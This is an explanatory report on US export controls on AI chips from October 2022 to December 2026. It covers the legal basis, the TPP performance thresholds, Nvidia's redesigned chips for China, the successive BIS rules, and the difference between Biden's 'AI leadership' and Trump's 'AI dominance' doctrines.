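# US AI chip export controls from Biden to Trump: continuity and change in doctrine

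## What are AI chip controls, and where does their purpose show?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a federal licence before sending certain advanced processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries and customers. The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, chiefly to limit what China could buy. The second Trump administration inherited them in January 2025 and has since loosened some, left others unchanged and added new ones. Biden's officials described their goal as "AI leadership", while Trump's speak of "AI dominance". How much the policy changed along with the wording is disputed, and settling the question requires some knowledge of chips and licensing law.

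Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work far better than an ordinary processor, which runs a few streams of instructions very quickly, because a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work simultaneously. Running a finished model, called inference, needs the same kind of arithmetic.

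The leading designer of these chips is Nvidia, a Californian company founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) dates the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. Both companies design their processors but have them made in outside factories, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Only a few firms can do this work. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data, which is also in short supply. A government can therefore control most of the world's supply of AI chips by controlling a handful of designers, factories and toolmakers. Because the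 chips are scarce, selling one to China may also mean that an American customer has to wait.

### How an export control works

The legal authority for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. BIS may change them without the advance notice and public comment that most federal regulation requires, which is one reason chip policy has changed so quickly.

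Congress gave the Act several purposes, codified in the U.S. Code's title *War and National Defense*. One is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country to the detriment of US security. Congress also made technological leadership a matter of national security, stated that such leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets", and ordered officials to keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership. It treated controls as generally less effective when the United States alone applies them to goods widely available elsewhere. Officials may use the authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed, which Congress did not rank.

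That leaves room for two quite different policies. One is denial, which aims to keep an adversary from obtaining advanced computing power at all, and the clause on military potential supports it. The other is based on the market-share argument, the claim that US security is better served when foreign developers, including Chinese ones, depend on American chips. Its supporters can point to the clause on competitiveness. The focus on China began before Biden. The first Trump administration had already used export controls primarily against Chinese technology, with the telecommunications firm Huawei as a leading target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

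BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a code, which for AI chips is 3A090. An exporter first checks whether the chip meets the entry's technical description, then where it is going and who will receive it. If the rules cover both the chip and the destination, the exporter needs a licence from BIS to ship it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, even for a chip that falls outside the entry.

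A separate licensing policy determines how officials treat each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, with no presumption either way. The licence requirement and the licensing policy can change independently. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for China, leaving entry 3A090 unchanged, but switched the policy from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for a range of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. It expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

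The controls depend on the customer's nationality as well as its location. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence even for chips going to its data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May and traced it to November 2023.

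Since the chips are made in Taiwan, a rule covering only exports from the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US control to chips made abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip is covered if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The chip must also match 3A090 or a related entry, and the seller must know that it is bound for a controlled destination or for a company headquartered in a D:5 country. Advanced factories depend on American design software and production tools, so few powerful chips fall outside the rule. It stops Nvidia from selling such chips to China, and it also stops a Chinese company from designing its own and paying TSMC to make them.

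For a long time the rules did not cover renting chips. A Chinese firm could use controlled chips remotely by buying computing time in a data centre abroad, because nothing was exported to the firm. The law firm Wiley traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In that opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014 and did not substantially narrow it until November 2026.

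### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the version of the entry that BIS printed in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet figure, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts work at different lengths on one scale. For example, 300 trillion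 operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in 3A090.a, the paragraph that covers the most powerful chips.

If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the controls use the highest value. They count only "dense" performance, whereas the headline figures in Nvidia's datasheets often include the gain from "sparsity", a technique that skips certain zeros and doubles the advertised speed.

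NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, about 990 trillion, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same result. The B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA lists the DGX B200, a computer with eight of these chips, at 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, or 9,000 trillion per chip. Multiplying 9,000 by 4 gives a TPP of 36,000.

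The performance of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is harder to confirm. In the Nvidia forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer was told to contact the sales team. Analysts and resellers commonly use a figure of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Against the 4,800 threshold |
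|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 148 trillion at 16 bits (reported) | about 2,400 | half |
| H200 | about 990 trillion at 16 bits | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | about 9,000 trillion at 4 bits | about 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to avoid the rule's limits. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, and one of its ranges starts at a TPP of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368. The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a company cannot escape the limits by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one large one. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip avoids the density limits only if its area exceeds 740 square millimetres. The large Nvidia design from which the H20 derives measures about 814.

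TPP does not include memory speed, which is important because a chip generating text has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second, and the H20 reportedly moves about 4. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's, but the performance gap is much smaller for some kinds of inference. When BIS opened case-by-case review in January 2026, it set ceilings on both TPP (21,000) and memory speed (6.5 terabytes a second). The H200 is below both ceilings, while the B200 exceeds both.

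Fixed thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for its newer Rubin chip imply a TPP of about 140,000, almost nine times that of the H200. A sale that seems bold when officials approve it can therefore seem modest two years later, and a refusal can come to seem stricter.

### Aims, rules and licences

Doctrine here means a government's working idea of what the controls are for. It can be inferred from an administration's stated aims, what its rules require, and which licences it grants. These are different kinds of evidence, and they can conflict.

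Stated aims are the easiest evidence of purpose to find, but also the easiest to misread. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the first chip controls by citing China's military modernisation, which broadly fits a policy of denial. But when BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it cited "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", a phrase that Biden's officials could also have written. Ten months later, BIS announced a much stricter rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), along with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". (Federal agencies have used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026.) A reader could hardly tell from the language alone which of the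 two 2026 rules loosened the controls and which tightened them.

Rules are more exact because companies face penalties for breaking them, but a rule can stay in the regulations after officials stop applying it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. During those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

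Licensing decisions are the best evidence of what a government will accept, because a rule that calls for case-by-case review could produce a hundred approvals or none. If the policy is denial, we would expect officials to refuse any chip that adds much to China's capacity, however large the order. If they are following the market-share argument, we would expect them to approve enough sales to keep Chinese buyers from turning to domestic suppliers. Licensing decisions are also the hardest evidence to get, because the Act largely shields licence applications from disclosure. Most of what outsiders know comes from company filings, officials' statements and press reports.

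An approval also does not guarantee that chips will be delivered. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Chinese government has warned companies against buying American chips. Weak sales after an approval may therefore result from a Chinese government decision and provide little evidence about US doctrine.

### Main events, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: BIS imposes the first controls on advanced AI chips for China.
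- October 2023: BIS rewrites the thresholds of 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- October 2024: President Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule; President Trump takes office and orders a policy of AI dominance.
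- April 2025: The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China, a decision it reverses in July.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2025: BIS suspends its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.
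- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answers senators' questions about chip smuggling into China.

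## What did the Biden administration mean by "AI leadership"?

President Biden set out his goals for AI and national security in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024, two years after the first chip controls and three months before he left office. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes it as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then.

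Biden named three objectives. The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its military and intelligence agencies should use powerful AI, with safeguards for human rights and privacy. And the government should work with allies on international rules for the technology. Biden proposed to judge American success partly by the country's influence on those rules, so a country could have the best chips and models and still not lead by his definition.

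### What Biden ordered

Most of the orders concern domestic capacity. Biden wrote that the United States must continue to develop the most sophisticated AI chips and build the most advanced data centres to keep its lead. His instructions on chips were modest. He gave his economic adviser 180 days to assess where the American AI industry's advantage lay, and suggested chip design, manufacture and packaging among the topics. He told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities, and told the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities and other researchers who could not afford their own.

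On energy, Biden asked the White House chief of staff's office to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre links that support it. The work had to fit the administration's climate goals. He used stronger language on talent, making it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI workers into the country and telling three departments to use every available legal authority to attract them.

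The orders on supply chains were defensive. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list how foreign actors might disrupt or compromise them. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would expose American AI training techniques or hardware advances.

Safety testing was voluntary for developers. Within 180 days, the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts on its own. The Energy Department took charge of nuclear risks.

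The memorandum's public text does not mention export controls, although the administration had spent two years restricting China's supply of chips. It refers to "competitors" and "adversaries" without naming China. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, appears mainly as a tester of models. A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI and may go further, but the published memorandum is a plan for building American strength and protecting it from theft.

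President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into his term, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he did so because Biden's document had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns chip exports. The rescission did not directly affect the export controls, because BIS had issued them under the Export Control Reform Act and never relied on the memorandum.

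### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, connected the controls to technological leadership three weeks before BIS issued the first of them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described a strategy of investing in science and industry, recruiting talent, working more closely with allies and protecting American technology, which included export controls. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

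Under a sliding scale, the government raises the permitted level as American chips improve, so a rival can always buy chips that are a few years old. BIS instead set a fixed level, so the gap between the chips a rival can buy and the best American chips widens with each new generation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992, just above the BIS threshold of 4,800.

Sullivan also said that the technology restrictions the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier in 2022 had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could harm adversaries and wear down their forces over time. This argument for denial is more aggressive than anything in the public memorandum.

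A country can also lengthen its lead by moving faster. In the same speech, Sullivan praised the CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the most effective policy would both restrict China's access to key technologies where security required it and promote the technology of the United States and its allies. The export rules cover the restrictions, and the 2024 memorandum covers the promotion.

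### The first controls and Nvidia's way round them

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. In it, the agency said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, and design and test weapons of mass destruction. It also said China was using AI surveillance tools to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights.

That rationale concerns soldiers, weapons designers and police, but the licence requirement applies to every buyer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the wider scope by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, which makes it hard to know where a product will end up. By that reasoning, an internet company's data centre is a potential military asset. Critics could accept the claims about Chinese weapons and still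 reject this step, because it turns a control on military use into a control on a country's computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip manufacturing in China at the same time as chip sales to it. Under the rules described in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to send goods to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips above set densities. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.) Officials would by default deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinational companies. Americans also needed a licence to help run advanced Chinese factories.

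The original definition of a controlled chip had a weakness, because a chip had to meet both of two conditions to fall within entry 3A090 (Federal Register, 2022). It had to score at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and slow links leave the chips waiting for each other.

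Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the chip-to-chip links of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second. The slower links made the chips less efficient in large clusters, but each chip could still do most AI calculations as fast as the original. Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

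| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate between chips | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Not required | Required |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Required | Required |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Not required | Required |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s (reported) | Not yet on sale | Not required |

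### Two rounds of tightening

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer rate from its test. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold of 4,800 or a new limit on performance density, which officials added to pre-empt further workarounds. Dropping the transfer rate was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both already scored above 4,800, though administration officials said the density limit would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

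BIS also extended its controls to less powerful chips. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), the new paragraph 3A090.b covered those that could still be used to train large AI systems. For some chips near the limit, a company could notify BIS of a planned sale, and officials would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a full licence.

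BIS also extended the presumption of denial to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, and introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It began requiring licences for a further group of countries through which buyers might route chips to China, but with a presumption of approval, because it mainly wanted to see where the chips went. Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023) records that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the package as closing loopholes and expected to update the rules "at least annually".

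By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concentrating on what China would need to make its own AI chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The memory controls addressed a specific gap, since a Chinese company that could design a capable processor and find a factory to make it might still lack the memory to go with it.

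The equipment rules covered tools made outside the United States, in some cases if they contained even one American chip. Japan and the Netherlands, both home to leading toolmakers, received exemptions. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that the two governments were expected to announce their own controls in exchange.

BIS said the package was meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem. It had already written in 2022 that Chinese production of advanced chips would be against American interests. Now officials openly aimed to hold back an industry, which is hard to describe as a narrow restriction on military goods even if that industry would eventually serve the military.

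### Was this pure denial?

The presumption of denial, the country-wide scope and the objectives of December 2024 all support the view that it was, but the treatment of the H20 does not. Nvidia released that chip after the October 2023 rule, and Biden's officials left it uncontrolled until the end of his term, even though BIS revised its chip rules in April and December 2024 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly about other countries, in January 2025.

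Raimondo's own remarks support both a broad and a narrow reading of the goal. At a defence forum in early December 2023, she warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product around a particular cut-off and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. Later that month, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, because most would have commercial uses, but that it could not sell the most powerful ones, which would let Chinese developers train frontier models. These remarks are consistent only if some chips are useful for AI but too weak to warrant controls, and officials have to decide where to set that threshold.

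For training, the H20 was arguably on the safe side of the line, because it has about 15% of the H100's TPP and a company would need many more of them to do the same work. For inference the case is weaker, because the H20 has fast memory and quick links to other chips. The officials who wrote the 2023 limits described the lower tier in terms of training. By December 2024 BIS was calling high-bandwidth memory critical to both training and inference, and it stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced stacks separately, though they could still buy an H20 with its memory attached. That is hard to reconcile with denial as a consistent principle. Officials may have judged the chip harmless, valued Nvidia's sales, or been slow to act. They needed no rule to leave the chip alone, so they published no rationale that would show which explanation is right.

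Commercial concerns do appear in the rules. In the preamble of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a "calibrated approach" meant to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or unduly interfering with trade. It exempted many chips for consumer products. It also published summaries of the objections it had received, with a reply to each, and these show which objections officials took seriously.

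One commenter argued that American companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, so lost sales would eventually weaken the technology the controls were meant to protect. BIS agreed that continued trade with China was important and said it had kept the controls focused for that reason, but added that such concerns could not deter it from acting on national security. Biden's officials therefore treated the cost to American companies as a reason to restrict fewer products, but not as a reason to sell China chips they considered dangerous. Supporters of the market-share argument go further and treat the sale itself as a benefit to security.

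Officials were also worried about acting alone. One commenter used Sullivan's own phrase to argue that the United States would struggle to keep as large a lead as possible if it alienated its allies and trading partners. Another warned that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts and software from their products to escape the foreign direct product rule. BIS refused to narrow the rule, but it promised to watch for signs of such redesign and to make changes as other countries adopted their own controls. It planned to submit the new chip entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls. The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands a year later suggest that the worry was real, since the administration gave up some of its legal reach to keep the two governments' support.

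Officials called this position "small yard, high fence", meaning that they would restrict few technologies but restrict them severely. The slogan fairly describes the policy on chip sales in 2022. It fits later policy less well, because each round of rules added products, countries and companies. By December 2024 the controls were considerably broader, although they still did not cover the H20.

### Leaks and substitution

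Some critics thought the controls were too easy to get round, and the A800 and H800 had shown how quickly a company could redesign a chip. BIS cited reports that restricted countries were obtaining chips through third countries. It responded by widening the licence requirements in 2023 and adding "red flags" for exporters to look for in an order. One commenter complained that Americans in venture capital and private equity were still helping Chinese chip companies find money, staff and equipment. BIS shared the concern and referred to Biden's separate executive order on investment abroad.

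The administration also defended its practice of acting first and consulting later. When companies asked for more time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese factories time to acquire key tools and allowed buyers to stockpile parts for supercomputers. This is a reasonable answer for the first rule, but it also shows a weakness of the yearly updates, since Chinese companies could stockpile any chip that BIS left legal until the next revision.

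Other critics said the controls would work against the United States by encouraging Chinese companies to replace American products. A commenter told BIS that the first rule had already significantly boosted China's suppliers of chipmaking materials. Another argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. If the military needed better ones, the critic said, Chinese companies could probably develop them, though more slowly and at significant cost.

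BIS conceded that some weapons do not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. It also accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps the controls had opened. It responded that it had targeted "gateway items", products that Chinese companies need and that nobody in China makes, and that it would monitor Chinese progress and adjust. It also asked the public for information on what Chinese companies could produce.

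The predicted higher costs and slower progress could still serve Biden's policy, because Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead, and a delay extends a lead even if China eventually catches up. It is also unclear how much the controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. BIS argued in December 2024 that China's leaders were already seeking it and had ordered or paid domestic companies to pursue it. The controls could still have made that push more urgent, since a Chinese company that can no longer rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from a domestic supplier, even one with a worse product.

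A more serious problem with the gateway argument is that it stops applying once a Chinese company can make the restricted item. A ban on selling that item then mainly hurts the American seller, and BIS has to look for something further up the supply chain that China still lacks. BIS followed this course in December 2024, when it added Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools and investment firms that finance the industry to the Entity List, along with chip factories.

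## What does the Trump administration mean by "AI dominance"?

President Trump made AI dominance official policy on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The title still uses the older word, "leadership", and in the opening section Trump promised to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI". The next section made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

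Trump's executive order on AI does not define "dominance." The only term it defines is AI, using the definition in an existing statute. Nothing in the order concerns chips or exports. Most of its instructions deal with Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked. Trump told officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of dominance. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In the first months, dominance therefore mostly meant deregulation at home, and it gave chip exporters no guidance on sales to China.

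### How far the two words differ

Trump kept using both "leadership" and "dominance" in his later orders. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, with an order describing a "race for global technology dominance" (reproduced by Ballotpedia in *Executive Order*, 2025). A month later, in an order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that American "leadership" in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". That wording makes leadership a means to dominance, though the drafters may only have wanted to avoid repeating a word.

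By June 2026, Trump was using "dominance" in an order about defending computer networks. The order promises a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). It presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's officials had also worried that AI could be used for attacks.

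"Dominance" can refer to two different goals. One is a very large lead, which Trump had in mind when he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the passage printed at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Apart from the tone, this is close to Jake Sullivan's 2022 position that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

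The other goal is to have everyone else depend on American products. When the White House (2025) released the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". The two goals are largely compatible in most countries, since a sale to Japan or Brazil spreads American technology and does little for a rival. They conflict in China, which is both the main rival and a very large market. An official who wants the largest lead would refuse to sell China good chips, but one who wants the widest use might sell them. The word "dominance" covers both goals, so the term alone doesn't determine whether to sell China those chips.

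### The change to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump also changed the federal government's name for the technology. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, according to the passage quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026).

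Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Politico's reporters described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

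Trump's executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" sets no new goal and covers no new technology. It gives Super Intelligence the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. The order therefore changes federal terminology but not the reach of federal law, as Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, so the order does not change the wording of the chip controls. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

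The new name is mainly a source of confusion for readers of export rules. The title of BIS's November 2026 rule on "American Super Intelligence Technology" refers to the same AI chips as before. But outside the government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in nearly every field, a usage that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and someone who knows only that meaning could misread the title. Agencies have also adopted the new name at different speeds, and Giella found some still writing "AI" in early December.

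The White House kept the language of leadership after the renaming. The menu on its website still read "Lead the World in AI" at the start of October, but Inside the Suits found that it read "Lead the World in SI" by the end of the month.

### What the Action Plan recommends abroad

In the Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, the administration finally said what dominance would require. The 28-page plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The law firm Steptoe observes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that security concerns run well beyond the third part and could affect the whole industry. Kratsios, Rubio and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, signed the introduction. They described the plan as policy recommendations, so it had no legal force until an agency acted on it.

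The international part of *America's AI Action Plan*, in the government's web version, begins with two aims in tension. The United States should "drive adoption" of American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world, and it should stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Of the seven items that follow, one concerns selling technology, three concern restricting it, and the others deal with international bodies, the testing of powerful models, and biosecurity.

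The AI Action Plan's item on exports calls for selling the full American AI technology stack, meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, from PYMNTS, quotes the plan's warning that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals. The Commerce Department was to collect proposals from groups of companies and choose among them, and other agencies, including the government's export lenders, would help close the deals.

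Here the plan makes a limited form of the market-share argument, applying it to countries that might otherwise buy from China. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), also reads the exports as largely a way to keep allies from depending on Chinese AI. An alliance with that purpose would hardly include China. The administration's plan does not argue that the United States would be safer if Chinese developers relied on American chips, which is the claim an official would need to justify sales to China.

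America's AI Action Plan takes the opposite approach to China's own access to chips. It says that advanced computing power makes possible both economic growth and new military capabilities, and that denying adversaries "access to this resource" is therefore "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". This is the plainest statement of denial in either administration's main AI strategy. It also explicitly treats the economic uses of computing power, alongside the military ones, as a reason for denying it, a position that BIS had approached indirectly in 2022 through military-civil fusion.

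The steps recommended under that heading all concern enforcement. The plan asks officials and companies to explore using location verification on advanced chips to check that they are not in countries of concern. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key. Defense One (2025) described the plan as imposing tracking requirements on advanced chips, but the plan only asks agencies to explore the idea.

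The AI Action Plan also asks the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers are diverting chips. The department could then carry out more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer. Biden's officials had mainly widened the licence requirement, whereas the plan puts more emphasis on catching people who break existing rules.

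The plan's next item calls for new Commerce Department controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, such as specialised pumps, valves and power supplies. The United States and its allies controlled the large machines but not many of the sub-systems, so a Chinese toolmaker could legally buy the parts and build a machine that it could not buy whole. Biden's officials had followed the same logic in their December 2024 rules. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* treats this item and the one on enforcement as the plan's main means of denying adversaries advanced AI.

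New controls of this kind achieve little if a Dutch or Japanese company makes the sale that an American one has to refuse, which officials call backfilling. The drafters wanted to encourage allies to adopt American controls and, if they backfilled anyway, to use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against them. A secondary tariff taxes one country's goods because of that country's dealings with another. Biden's officials had also used the reach of American law to press allies for matching controls, but the threat of tariffs was new.

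The plan's item on international bodies departs further from Biden, who had considered influence over global AI rules part of leadership. The plan criticizes many international proposals as burdensome or influenced by Chinese companies, and calls for American diplomats to argue for lighter rules. Kratsios took the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2026, where, according to Wiley, he urged governments not to create new international structures that could constrain innovation.

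### The National Security Strategy

Trump's National Security Strategy, dated November 2025 and released in early December, says the country has a vital interest in ensuring that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", "drive the world forward". This is Rubio's version of dominance, in which success means that other countries use American products. A passage on China reflects the other version, saying that keeping "economic and technological preeminence" is the surest way to prevent a large war in the long term.

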